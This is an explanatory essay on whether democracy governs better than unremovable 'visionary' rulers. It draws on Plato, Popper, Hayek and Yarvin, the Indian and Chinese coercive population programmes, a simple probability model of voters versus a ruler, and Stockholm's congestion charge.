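# Democracy as a check on visionary rule, and whether it tracks what people want

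## What is the argument, and what is it an argument against?

The instrumental argument for democracy is that, over the long run, countries whose people can vote their rulers in and out are better governed than countries that trust a gifted ruler to get things right. The argument is about the results of elections and doesn't depend on whether they are also fair. John Stuart Mill gave a classic statement of it in 1861, and the opposing view goes back to Plato. The dispute is current again, partly because a blogger with admirers in Washington and Silicon Valley wants to replace American democracy with an all-powerful chief executive, and partly because a few companies and officials now control the most capable AI systems.

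In premises, the argument runs like this:

1. All rulers make mistakes, including able and well-meaning ones.
2. The people who live under a policy usually notice the harm before the ruler does.
3. Elections, together with free speech, carry that knowledge to rulers and give them a selfish reason to act on it, since they want to keep their jobs.
4. If a ruler or a policy fails anyway, voters can replace it without violence.
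5. So, over time, democracy should do better than rule by someone with a free hand.

Few people would dispute that rulers make mistakes. The American philosopher John Dewey gave a well-known defence of the claim about who notices harm first. He observed that the wearer of a shoe knows that it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows better how to fix it. Experts may have the best remedies, but they depend on everyone else to learn where the trouble is. Mill made the point about incentives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, he argued that giving each subject a share of power forces decision-makers to consider the interests of more people than an aristocracy or a monarch would.

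The premises support the conclusion less strongly than they appear to. The conclusion is a comparison, and a king can also hear complaints and change his mind, so the premises have to hold more strongly for elected rulers than for him. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that most mistakes can still be fixed at the next election.

### Two supports that can stand apart

The argument depends on distinguishing two things elections might provide, responsiveness and reversibility. Responsiveness is the degree to which policy changes when what people want changes. Reversibility is the ability to undo a policy or remove a ruler without violence after seeing the results. People tend to conflate the two because elections are meant to provide both, but either could exist without the other.

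A king who read every petition, commissioned monthly surveys and adjusted his laws to suit would make highly responsive policy, but only until he lost interest, went mad or died, and then his subjects would have no recourse. Now suppose a republic's voters throw out the government whenever times are bad, but their ballots are so crude that no incoming government can work out what they wanted instead. Each new government tries its own plan. Policy wouldn't follow opinion at all, yet no disastrous plan would last much longer than one term.

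Evidence that elected governments ignore public opinion would weaken the argument but not refute it. Karl Popper, the twentieth century's best-known defender of reform in small, correctable steps, based his case for democracy almost entirely on voters' ability to remove their rulers.

Responsiveness also has a stricter form, which philosophers call tracking. A government tracks what people want if it does what they want because they want it, so it would have acted differently if they had wanted something else. A ruler isn't tracking what his subjects want if he merely happens to share their tastes, or if he uses his control of the newspapers to teach them to want what he gives them.

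### A definition narrow enough to test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines democracy broadly, as collective decision-making with some kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage. That definition covers families and firms as well as states, which is useful in philosophy but too broad for checking a claim about results. For that purpose, democracy should mean a government whose leaders the voters choose, and can remove, in regular competitive elections with free speech and a broad franchise.

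This is a thin definition. It leaves out equality of wealth and influence, as well as wise deliberation. It also allows officials wide discretion to rule as they see fit between elections, which *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) includes in its account of representative government. Most of the checking therefore has to come from the prospect of the next vote and from what people are free to say in the meantime.

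The definition can make democracy look better than it is. A country stops being a democracy when its elected leader shuts the newspapers and cancels elections, so someone comparing the two systems carelessly will attribute everything he does afterwards to autocracy. Opponents of democracy are right to object. If elections sometimes put a dictator in power, a fair test has to count that among their results.

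### The case for rule by those who know

In this argument, the opposite of democracy is visionary rule, in which a person or small group acts on their own plan and the governed cannot remove them. Its natural advocate is the system-builder, who designs a whole social or technical order in advance and wants the power to put it in place. Visionary rule need not be cruel, and its best advocates have never defended cruelty.

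Plato's version, in the *Republic*, is about knowledge. He describes a ship whose owner is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of the sea. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation and they insist it can't be taught. Their skill is in persuading or drugging the owner so that they can take over. They think the one man aboard who understands the stars and winds is a useless stargazer. The owner represents the people, the sailors represent politicians, and the stargazer represents the philosopher.

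The image illustrates an argument about how rulers are selected. Governing well takes rare ability and long training, and most people have neither. Yet to win office, a politician has to appeal to what most people already think, so elections reward skill at persuasion, which is a different skill from governing. Plato's remedy is to give power to philosopher-kings, whom the city has trained from youth in wisdom and character.

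The navigator argument is strong on how to achieve a goal but weaker on which goal to choose. A navigator knows how to reach a port, but that doesn't mean he knows which port the passengers want. Dewey's point that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches applies to rule by philosophers too.

Thomas Hobbes, writing in 1651, cared more about unity than wisdom. He thought that in a large electorate or assembly, no single person makes much difference to the outcome, so nobody feels responsible for it, and ambitious men get ahead by stirring up faction. A monarch, in his view, at least takes responsibility for his decisions. Voltaire drew on both concerns in hoping for an enlightened despot, a ruler with unlimited power and modern ideas. The Elysian's *So, America wants a dictator* describes his admiration for Frederick the Great of Prussia, who promoted the arts, science and reform. Today's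 admirers of unelected rule more often cite Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore, Deng Xiaoping's China, or Dubai.

### Yarvin's chief executive

The most elaborate recent proposal comes from Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer and blogger who first wrote under the name Mencius Moldbug. He set it out in *Against political freedom* (2007), on his blog Unqualified Reservations. The proposal is more careful than the slogans now circulating about it.

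In Yarvin's account, a state is a business that owns a country. Its owners hold tradable shares and elect a board, which hires and fires the managers. The residents are customers and have no vote. Yarvin argues that such a state would treat them decently because doing so is profitable. Suppose its income comes from a property tax at a rate fixed by contract. Each property owner declares a price, pays tax on it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price, so nobody gains by declaring a false value. The state's income can then rise only if property values rise, and anything that makes the country a worse place to live costs the shareholders money. Breaking promises also costs them money, because investors put a lower value on a state that people can't trust.

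This scheme eliminates politics. Residents might be able to submit comments and answer occasional surveys, but no group of them could force the government to do anything. Yarvin expects this to make speech freer, because a government that public opinion can't threaten has no reason to police it. He also argues that parties are organisations for seizing power, and that democracy turns into fascism or communism when one party wins outright.

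In *Moldbug Sold Out*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander identifies the safeguards in Yarvin's early design. The ruler must not owe his position to an election, a protected board must be able to dismiss him, and the world must consist of many small competing states so that unhappy residents can move. Yarvin also proposed cryptographic locks on all government weapons, so that a mutinous army couldn't use them.

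This is a serious rival because it offers a substitute for each function of elections. Property prices replace votes as a signal of what people want, and the board replaces the electorate as the body that can say no. Neither substitute quite works. A tenant wants cheap rent, but a government that depends on high property values has good reason to deny it to him. The state would give people what they want only where their wants raise land prices, so it would fall well short of tracking what they want.

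Muzainy Shahiefisally, in Compact's *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch*, points out that a real chief executive is not a monarch, since he can be removed by directors whom shareholders elect every year. Someone could also buy enough shares to pack the board and rewrite the company's constitution, including the clause that lets residents leave. Residents can never remove the ruler under this plan, so it counts as visionary rule even though somebody else always can.

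Alexander complains that Yarvin has since dropped the safeguards and kept the dictator. Two accounts of Yarvin's more recent views give this some support, and neither mentions a board. *Who is Curtis Yarvin, the monarchist, anti-democracy blogger?* reports that he now wants a "creative and visionary leader", a start-up founder in the mould of Napoleon or Lenin, to seize absolute power and build something new. The Independent's *Commentator who reportedly influenced JD Vance’s politics calls Trump admin a ‘failure’* reports that in December 2025 he called the second Trump administration a tragedy because it had let its early momentum go without consolidating power.

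Yarvin's current complaint is that democracy is "very weak" because policies such as mass immigration persist although strong majorities oppose them. He said this in an interview with the *New York Times*, which a commenter on Astral Codex Ten quoted. He is faulting the American government for ignoring its voters, but a ruler who needs nobody's approval would be free to ignore them too.

These writers promise four things from visionary rule. Plato promises knowledgeable rulers. Yarvin promises speed, because an order from the top needs no coalition behind it. Yarvin and Hobbes both hope for coherence, with a single plan instead of many compromises. The fourth promise is a long horizon, because an owner or a dynasty has a stake in the country decades from now, while an elected politician looks to the next vote. Coherence, at least, doesn't require a ruler who can't be removed. A writer at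 Outside the Beltway replies to Yarvin that a prime minister with a parliamentary majority is already a chief executive, and voters can still remove him.

### What would refute it

Many people support democracy for reasons that don't depend on whether it produces better results than other systems. The philosopher Peter Singer treats it as a fair compromise. He argues that everyone who insists on his own plan for society is in effect claiming to be dictator, and since these claims can't all succeed, each person settles for an equal say. John Locke argued that people who agree to form a political society thereby consent to let the majority decide how to organise it. Others appeal to a right of self-government, which includes a right to make bad decisions. Someone who holds one of these views could learn that dictatorships produce richer and healthier countries and still consistently support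 democracy.

Fairness alone may not justify elections, though. David Estlund, who combines arguments from fairness and from results, notes that a coin flip is also fair, so anyone who prefers a vote to a coin flip must expect the vote to do better than chance. *What Could Justify Representative Democracy* also suggests that the justification may have to rest partly on results. Equality gives good reasons to prefer elected government to oligarchy or hereditary monarchy, but it is hard to reconcile with the wide discretion that elected officials have.

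The instrumental argument, by contrast, stands or falls with facts. Any of these findings would hurt it:

- Voters can't tell bad government from bad luck, so that elections reward and punish more or less at random.
- Elected governments take no notice of what voters want, even with their jobs at stake.
- A change of government leaves policy where it was, because the same officials, donors or parties go on deciding.
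- Unremovable rulers, taking the bad ones with the good, make fewer or smaller mistakes over time.

If sound evidence showed that rulers who cannot be removed do better, the conclusion would fail even if every premise were true. That evidence would have to compare governments as they actually arise. Comparing an ideal philosopher with an average parliament proves nothing, because nobody has a reliable way to find such a philosopher or keep him ideal.

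The claim is that democracy usually does better over time, so single cases prove little. A well-run Singapore is compatible with that claim, and so is an elected government that starts a foolish war. The economist William Easterly, quoted in The Elysian, called autocracy "a gamble that could either yield a Lee Kuan Yew or a Mobutu". Mobutu was the dictator who enriched himself while impoverishing what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Someone could accept that the best autocrats outdo any parliament and still reject autocracy because of the risk of getting a ruler like Mobutu.

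It also matters whether the claim is that democracy prevents disasters or that it finds the best policy. Amartya Sen's observation that no substantial famine has struck an independent democracy with a relatively free press is about disasters. The most ambitious claim that democracy finds the best policy rests on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the better of two options, and all vote sincerely and independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the electorate grows. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 97.7 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives 99.97 percent, which is too high for those numbers. Critics reply that real voters copy one another and share biases.

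The argument from mistakes and removal requires much less than Condorcet's theorem does. Voters only have to recognise afterwards that things have gone badly and be able to act on it, without knowing in advance which policy is best. Because this standard is modest, a democracy could meet it and still be mediocre, avoiding catastrophe for decades without ever finding the policy that a brilliant ruler would have chosen in his first year.

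Even the modest version faces two objections. The first is that voters make mistakes, because many know little about politics and reason in ways that protect their existing loyalties. Some critics therefore favour epistocracy, which gives more power to people judged more knowledgeable. The second is that democracies are slow. In *The future of liberalism*, a European Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode, Yarvin argues that modern governments are too bound by procedure to cope with technological change. Slowness casts doubt on the assumption that mistakes can wait for the next election. Voters can't undo a harm that becomes permanent within a single term, even if they punish the people who caused it.

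## Why might trial and error do better than a visionary's plan?

Plato wanted the wisest to rule. Most of his critics have replied that ordinary people are wiser than he thought, or that they have a right to govern themselves even if they aren't. The Austrian philosopher Karl Popper argued instead that "who should rule?" was the wrong question. Popper had watched democracies collapse across Europe, and he made this argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he wrote while teaching in New Zealand.

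### Removing rulers instead of finding the best ones

Popper explained the mistake in an essay for The Economist, *From the archives* (1988). Plato asked who should rule. Medieval Christians answered that God should, through his representatives on earth. Marx's answer was the workers, and the usual democratic answer is the people. Whichever answer we choose, we can only hope that the ruler rules well. Popper asked instead how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage", a line from his book quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*.

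His answer was that a majority should be able to dismiss the government without bloodshed. He didn't claim that majorities are always or even usually right. He thought the ancient Athenians had understood this, because they knew that voters could give a popular man the powers of a tyrant. To guard against this, they could banish someone by ostracism without trying him or finding him guilty of anything.

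The change of question helps with the old puzzle of what should happen if the people vote for a dictator. If the people have a right to rule, it is hard to explain why they may not give that right away. Popper had no such difficulty. He thought that no majority, however large, should be able to abolish the rule that lets later majorities dismiss the government, though a constitution that forbids this can still fail to prevent it.

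Popper asked little of voters. He liked to quote Pericles, the Athenian statesman, who said that only a few people may originate a policy but everyone is able to judge it. He thought election day should be a "Day of Judgment", on which people who have lived through a party's term decide whether they want more of it. But they can only judge a government if they know who was in charge, so Popper disliked proportional representation, which tends to produce coalitions. Partners in a coalition can blame one another, and a leader who has lost his majority can stay in office by finding a small party to support him. Popper preferred two large parties, as in Britain and the United States. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a single party seldom controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so American voters often can't tell whom to blame either.

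The argument so far is about limiting damage. To show that democracies should improve over time, Popper also needed to explain how a society learns what works.

### Why nobody can test a blueprint

Popper gave that account in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*, and reused much of its wording in the ninth chapter of *The Open Society*. The software blogger leontrolski (2022) reprinted the lecture in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, partly to warn programmers who want to tear everything down and build something perfect. In the lecture, Popper argues against the system-builder, whom he calls the Utopian engineer, but first he states the engineer's case fairly. On this view, acting rationally requires a goal, and a politician who hasn't settled on his final goal can't tell whether today's measures bring it closer. He should therefore draw up a blueprint of the ideal society before he does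 anything else.

Popper's main objection to a visionary's plan for society is that nobody knows enough to draw it up. A mechanical engineer can plan a whole factory on paper only because he and his predecessors have already made their mistakes on earlier machines, one part at a time. Nobody has comparable experience of rebuilding societies.

System-builders can reasonably reply that if we lack experience, we should get it through large experiments, because we would learn little about socialism from a socialist village in a capitalist country. Popper agreed about the village but denied that a realistic experiment has to change everything. A government that introduces a new tax, a new kind of insurance or a new penal law is experimenting on a real society under normal conditions, and because it has changed only one institution, it has some chance of seeing what the change did. If a government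 instead reorganises the farms, courts, schools and prices within the same five years and the harvest falls, the cause could be any of the changes, some combination of them, or the weather, and running the experiment on a larger scale wouldn't make it easier to tell which.

This is one reason Popper preferred small, correctable reforms, which he called piecemeal social engineering. Another is that people who disagree about the ideal society can often agree that unemployment or disease is bad, so a reformer who tackles the most urgent evils is more likely to win consent and less likely to need force.

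His argument about complaint is the most important one for democracy, and it applies to well-meaning dictators too. Rebuilding a society takes a long time and makes life harder for many people while it lasts. They will complain, and some of their complaints will be selfish or shortsighted. A ruler who stopped for every complaint would never finish, so he has to ignore or silence many of them. But he cannot reliably silence the unreasonable complaints and still hear the reasonable ones, and people who have seen critics silenced will keep quiet about both. He then loses the information he needs to tell whether his measures are doing what he intended.

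A visionary's plan becomes riskier the longer it takes. The planner will probably die before the work is finished, and if his successors don't share his ideal, people will have suffered for nothing. Even if he lives, his ideas may change, and the steps he has taken may lead away from what he now wants. Meanwhile, powerful people whose careers depend on the plan have a strong incentive to report that it's going well.

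The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, finds a gap in Popper's argument that we cannot know enough to plan a whole society. Popper's reason is that we haven't had enough practice, which leaves open that we might learn with practice. McKenzie Alexander thinks Popper was right anyway, because the Soviet Union had decades of practice at such planning and still couldn't do it. That seems a better basis for the claim, but it makes the claim a generalisation from experience, which future experience could overturn.

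Popper's distinction is also harder to apply than it looks. In the 1940 lecture he said that piecemeal reform was the only method that had ever worked anywhere, "Russia included". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he then regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. He wrote this after the collectivisation of agriculture, which caused some 10 million deaths according to the same article. The full facts weren't yet known abroad, and he later became a firm opponent of Soviet communism. But if Popper himself could misclassify the Soviet Union, a politician could easily persuade himself that his favourite project was only a modest reform.

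### What planners can't see from the centre

Friedrich Hayek, the economist who helped Popper get his book published, thought central planners would fail even if everybody told them the truth. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local and short-lived. A shipper knows which ship is half empty this week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to break. No ministry could collect all this before it went out of date. Hayek thought prices solve the problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why.

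McKenzie Alexander takes two examples of the problem from a BBC documentary about Soviet planning. Planners told funeral directors how many coffins to make, based on a forecast of deaths. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, the funeral directors still had to make the other 200. Planners also measured output by the raw materials a factory used, and workers could meet that target most easily by making everything bigger. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to know why sofas were getting bigger and why chandeliers had become so heavy that they might pull out of their ceilings.

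Hayek's argument supports markets more directly than it supports elections. A dictator can run a market economy and let prices coordinate it, as Curtis Yarvin's proposed state would. But prices only reflect what people buy and sell. A ruler can't learn from them that a policeman beats suspects, or what it is like to live under a particular law, so people need some other way to report these things. It is doubtful that votes are a good way to do this, since a vote carries far less detail than a price.

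James C. Scott, an American political scientist, asked why some state plans end in catastrophe while others are merely disappointing. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he named four conditions that occur together in the worst cases:

- The state simplifies a complicated society so that officials can count it and manage it from a distance.
- Its leaders have great confidence that science entitles them to redesign how people live.
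- The state is willing and able to use force to carry out the design.
- The society has no independent groups strong enough to resist.

Every modern government meets the first condition, and many elected ones have met the second. Democracy mainly affects the other two, because opponents can organise and voters can remove leaders. On Scott's account, elected governments will also draw up arrogant plans, but they will find it harder to pursue them to the point of disaster.

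### Two population programmes

India and China both tried to cut their birth rates by force in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Leaders in both countries believed that population growth threatened the nation's future. India's coercive drive lasted less than two years, while China's lasted thirty-five.

Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, had come to power through elections. In June 1975 a court found her guilty of electoral misconduct, and on 25 June she imposed the Emergency. According to The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University, the authorities jailed her opponents without trial, censored the press and stopped parliament from functioning. Her younger son, Sanjay, who held no elected office, took up population control. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* quotes the historian Ramachandra Guha, who thought the subject attracted Sanjay because the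 task was on a heroic scale and everyone agreed it was important.

In September 1976, Indian doctors carried out more than 1.7 million sterilisations, as many as in an average year of the preceding decade, according to Yamini Aiyar (2025) in the Hindustan Times. The total for 1976–77 was about 8.1 million, which Live History India's *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation* puts at three times the previous year's. Most of the operations were vasectomies, and many of the men had not consented, according to The Week's *50 years after Emergency India confronts its sterilisation past* (2025). When people resisted, police opened fire. Live History India gives a death toll of more than a dozen in Old Delhi and more than 50 in the northern town of Muzaffarnagar.

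Gandhi called a general election in January 1977 and lost it in March. Her Congress party took 35.54 percent of the vote, according to Tariq Ali's *The Fall of Congress in India*. In *The World*, a report for Time magazine, Lawrence Malkin blamed the sterilisation campaign for the defeat more than any other issue. The regional results fit that view, since Congress did badly in the north, where most of the operations took place, and made gains in the south. But north and south India differ in many other ways, so the results don't prove that the campaign was the main cause.

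Outlook India reports that the sterilisation campaign broke off in January, when Gandhi announced the election and before anyone had voted, although people often say that the voters stopped it. If fear of the voters was the reason, elections can correct a policy before they remove anyone from office. The vote then took power from the people who might have started the campaign again.

China's leaders adopted the one-child policy in 1979–80 on the advice of Song Jian, a Soviet-trained missile scientist who specialised in cybernetics, the study of how to control machines. He was also a protégé of Mao's trusted science adviser, according to the UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traced his influence in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005). Song adapted the work of the Club of Rome, a Western group that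 had forecast disaster from unchecked growth, and made his own projections of China's population. He persuaded the leadership that limiting almost every couple to one child was the only solution. Greenhalgh grants that his scientific authority broke a political deadlock, which admirers of visionary rule would count in its favour.

The birth rate was already falling steeply, from 5.5 children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 in 1980, according to ThinkAdvisor's *China's One-Child Policy* (2014). *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) calls it a myth that rapid growth had continued until Mao's death and left no choice but coercion. By 2005 the policy's harms were clear enough for the demographer Wang Feng to set them out in *Can China Afford to Continue Its One-Child Policy?* He described a growing number of old people without enough support, many more boys than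 girls because parents aborted female foetuses, and higher death rates among infant girls. The government also no longer had credible birth records, because the policy had made honest reporting dangerous. Officials therefore lacked reliable figures for judging the policy, which is close to what Popper predicted.

In the 1990s, the agency that enforced China's one-child policy claimed that the policy had prevented 400 million births. Its researchers got this number by extending the birth-rate trend of 1950–70 into later decades. This ignored the large fall of the 1970s, most of which came before the policy. Demographers later disputed the figure. Three of them, Wang, Cai and Gu (2013), asked in *Population, Policy, and Politics* why the government had kept a measure with such well-known harms for longer than its own creators had expected to need it. The policy ended on 1 January 2016, which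 *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (Wang, Gu and Cai, 2016) judged at least ten years too late.

These two cases illustrate the argument but don't prove it, and they are well known partly because they fit it so neatly. There are at least four reasons for caution.

India was not a working democracy while the worst of this happened. An elected leader had suspended it, so the Emergency itself counts as a result of elections. The correction also depended on her decision to hold an election, which another ruler might not have called.

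Coercion didn't begin with the Emergency either. The Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package* notes that India was already pursuing population control, and using pressure to achieve it, before 1975, while elections were running normally.

The comparison favours India because some of the harms in China were slower to appear. A man dragged to a sterilisation camp knows at once what the government has done to him, while a population's ageing takes decades to show. Voters in a democratic China would have felt the intrusion into their families immediately, but they might have been slow to notice the other harms.

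China's leaders did eventually change course without an election. In the same years that they imposed the one-child limit on a country of a billion people, they also tested foreign investment in a few coastal zones before extending it elsewhere. So a ruler whom nobody can remove may still proceed by trial and error. But the Chinese public had no way to make the government do so when it didn't want to.

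India's voters ended the campaign, but the operations were permanent for most of the people who had them. The Week reports that memories of the campaign still affect public health debate in India fifty years later.

### Predicting results and judging them

A small model shows how much the argument asks of voters. It is this reference's own illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose a good policy gains a country 1 point a year and a bad one loses it 1 point. A visionary picks a good policy with probability 0.7 and never changes his choice. On average, the country gains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points a year, or 8 points over twenty years.

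The electorate is much worse at choosing. It picks its first policy at random, so the policy has a 0.5 chance of being good. But every four years the voters look at the results and either keep the policy or replace it with another random one. They judge the results correctly with probability *q*.

Let *g* be the chance that the current policy is good. If it is good, the voters keep it with probability *q*. If they wrongly throw it out, the replacement is good half the time, so the next policy is good with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)/2, or (1 + *q*)/2. If the current policy is bad, they have to notice this and then be lucky with the replacement, which happens with probability *q*/2. Weighting the two cases by *g* and 1 − *g* gives the chance that the next policy is good:

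*g*(1 + *q*)/2 + (1 − *g*)*q*/2 = (*g* + *q*)/2

So with each new term, the chance of a good policy, *g*, moves half of the remaining distance towards *q*. If *q* is 0.9, *g* goes from 0.5 to 0.7, then 0.8, 0.85 and 0.875. A four-year term scores 4(2*g* − 1) on average, and the five terms add up to 12.25(2*q* − 1).

| Chance that voters judge results correctly (*q*) | Electorate's total over 20 years | Electorate's yearly average in the long run |
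|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.45 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 7.35 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | 12.25 | 1.0 |

The visionary's figures are 8 and 0.4. Over twenty years, the voters beat him only if *q* is above about 0.83. That's a demanding standard, and we would need evidence to know whether real voters come close. Over a very long period, *q* only has to be above 0.7, because the poor start matters less over time. Even voters who are right 90 percent of the time are behind for the first twelve years, which may help to explain why visionary rule can look so good at first.

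Popper's case rests on the belief that voters can recognise results afterwards much more easily than a visionary can predict them. This is often true, although nearly everyone can misjudge an economy that's booming on borrowed money.

Comparing averages also leaves out the gamble that William Easterly saw in autocracy. When *q* is about 0.83, both systems do equally well on average, but the visionary has a 30 percent chance of twenty bad years in a row, compared with about 6 percent for the electorate.

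If mistakes can't be undone, the visionary's plan does better than trial and error. Suppose a single bad term ruins the country for good. The visionary chooses once and avoids ruin 70 percent of the time. The electorate's first choice is random, so it avoids ruin at most half the time, even if it judges results perfectly, because the damage is already permanent when it sees the first bad result. With *q* at 0.9, its chance of avoiding ruin for five terms is about 41 percent.

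In the model, the visionary never learns, which is unfair to him. Suppose he also reviews his policy every four years, judges the results correctly with some probability, and picks a good replacement with his usual probability of 0.7. If he judges as well as the voters do, he beats them easily. When both judge correctly with probability 0.9, he earns about 15 over twenty years, compared with their 9.8. He can match those voters over twenty years by judging correctly only about 59 percent of the time, though he'd need about 79 percent to match them in the long run.

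This result counts against the view that the ability to learn from mistakes is enough to make democracy superior. If an unremovable ruler is open-minded and well informed, he can learn from his mistakes too, and he starts with better guesses. The case for democracy has to be that such rulers usually aren't open-minded or well informed, or don't stay that way. Popper's point about silenced complaints supports this. A ruler who hears only praise will think every policy is working and keep them all, which makes him the stubborn visionary of the original model. China's birth records show how this can happen to a government full of capable people.

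The model also understates the electorate's chances, because it assumes that elected governments choose policies no better than a coin toss would. If they chose well 60 percent of the time, voters would need a *q* of only about 0.68 to beat the stubborn visionary over twenty years. If their advisers chose as well as he does, voters would only have to judge results better than chance.

Felix Gerlsbeck (2013), in *Experimental Democracy*, defends such an arrangement. He doubts that any one way of making decisions is reliable for every problem, so he would let a society use several, as long as all of them stay under effective democratic control. In his theory, the main job of democratic institutions is to provide feedback. He expects this system to make progress over time, even though it may often get things wrong.

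Nothing in the model explains where the figure of 0.7 comes from. It has to be an average over everyone who might actually gain unlimited power, including people like Mobutu. Popper thought excellent leaders were a matter of luck and that no rational method could produce them. If he was right, the figure could easily be below 0.5, and a stubborn visionary would then do worse than voters who judge no better than a coin toss.

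### Large changes and bad starting points

The most obvious objection to piecemeal reform is that some changes can't be made gradually. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night, because it couldn't safely move some vehicles before others. The government went ahead even though a large majority had voted against the change in a referendum twelve years earlier.

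Sweden had the example of its neighbours, so it knew roughly what would happen. The objection is harder to answer when problems are interconnected and nobody has solved them before. McKenzie Alexander explains why with a model from evolutionary biology, a range of hills in which height stands for how well a society works. A reformer who only takes steps upwards will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there is a mountain across the valley. To reach the mountain, the reformer has to change several things together and accept that life will get worse for a while. Voters who review the results every four years might end the reform while life is still getting worse.

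McKenzie Alexander argues that Popper offered a false choice between mending one institution and rebuilding everything, because a government can also tackle several connected problems with a coordinated programme. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War. He admits that it is harder to win support for such programmes in good times, because people are more willing to accept upheaval when a crisis has already disrupted their lives.

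Both leaders had to face the voters. Attlee lost office in 1951, and the Conservatives who replaced him returned the steel industry to private owners but kept the National Health Service. This was trial and error on a large scale. These examples count against Popper's preference for changing one institution at a time, but not against his case for governments that voters can remove.

The Turkish philosopher Gürol Irzik makes a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries. As Oseni Taiwo Afisi (2020) reports in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, Irzik accepts that changing one thing at a time makes mistakes easier to spot, but argues that a country with many urgent problems would wait far too long for results. He suggests that reformers change several things at once and use statistics to estimate the effect of each. Afisi, who writes from Nigeria, agrees,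 and adds that society keeps changing during any experiment anyway. Their proposal gives up some certainty in return for speed, and statistics can only recover part of it. If every region gets the same five reforms in the same year, statistics can't separate their effects. A government that wants to move quickly and still learn which reforms work would have to introduce them in different places or at different times.

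Piecemeal reform may also favour people who are already doing well, because it starts from existing institutions and reformers have to justify each departure from them. Popper could reply that he wanted governments to begin with the worst suffering, and that abolishing a cruel institution is still a change to one institution. But somebody has to decide which suffering is most urgent, and the people who suffer most may have no say. People enslaved in the British colonies knew better than anyone in parliament what slavery did to them, but none of them could vote. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and did not pass a law to end slavery in most of the colonies until 1833. Even then, it compensated the owners and made most of the people it freed go on working for them as "apprentices" until 1838.

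## How could elections tell a government what people want?

A ballot paper holds very little information. In a two-party election, a voter has one mark to express her views on taxes, schools, wars and the prime minister's honesty. Even a government that wanted to obey her would struggle to work out what she meant.

A government also has to decide which of a voter's wants to act on. "What people want" can mean the preferences they state now, what they would endorse after living with the results, or what is good for them. A road charge in Sweden shows how much these can differ.

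### Stockholm's congestion charge

In January 2006 Stockholm began a trial in which drivers paid to cross the city's inner boundary. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* recounts that the small Green party had insisted on the trial in exchange for supporting the national government, although the city's mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. According to the Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020), a poll just before the trial put support at 43 percent. The trial ended in July, and seven weeks later 53 percent of the city's voters chose to keep the charge.

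The trial was a mistake if a government should follow people's stated preferences. It was right if a government should do what people would endorse afterwards, though only by a small margin.

Neither figure shows whether the charge was good for people. Börjesson and Fukushima (2025) analysed records covering all Swedish citizens and their cars, and found the charge weakly regressive, meaning that it takes a slightly larger share of income from poorer people. But Emilia Simeonova and colleagues (2021), in *Congestion Pricing, Air Pollution, and Children's Health*, found that it reduced air pollution by 5 to 15 percent and that fewer young children had acute asthma attacks. The health benefits built up over several years, so voters in 2006 could not have seen most of them. A low-paid driver might have opposed the charge in 2005, voted for it in 2006 because the streets were more pleasant, and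 still lost more money than his shorter journeys were worth to him.

Visionaries like to appeal to what people would endorse afterwards, because they can then say that everyone will be grateful in the end. Stockholm was different because its congestion charge trial had an end date and a vote soon followed. But the government was tracking what people wanted only if it would have dropped the charge had 53 percent voted against it. We can't be sure that it would have, but the parties that won national office that autumn had opposed the charge, and they made it permanent in 2007. The referendum probably influenced them, though they also liked having the revenue to spend on roads.

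The timing of a vote affects whether it measures what people expect to want or what they want after trying it. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* contrasts the city with Edinburgh, where voters rejected a charge before they had tried one. The organisation campaigns for such charges, and the two cities differ in other ways, but Stockholm's voters could judge the charge from experience, while Edinburgh's had to predict whether they would want it. General elections measure both, since voters judge a government's record and choose between promises at the same time.

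### Guests, guardians and shoes

Plato thought that people who can't navigate shouldn't choose the navigator. Aristotle considered this objection in the third book of his *Politics*, which Classical Wisdom reprints. He admitted that we let doctors judge doctors, and that geometers would seem to be the right people to choose a geometer. But he thought that many ordinary people together might judge as well as experts, because each understands a different part. He also thought that the maker of a thing isn't always its best judge. Someone who lives in a house can judge it better than the builder, and a guest can judge a feast better than the cook. Even a pilot, Plato's model of an expert, judges a rudder as its user, since a carpenter made it.

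Aristotle concluded from this that ordinary citizens should elect officials and call them to account, but shouldn't hold the highest offices individually. He also doubted that the argument applied to every group of people.

The comparison of voters to dinner guests also has limits. Voters know whether they like what a government has done so far, but they may not know that its policies will harm them later, or whether any government could have done better in the same circumstances. Each voter has also experienced only how those policies affected them personally.

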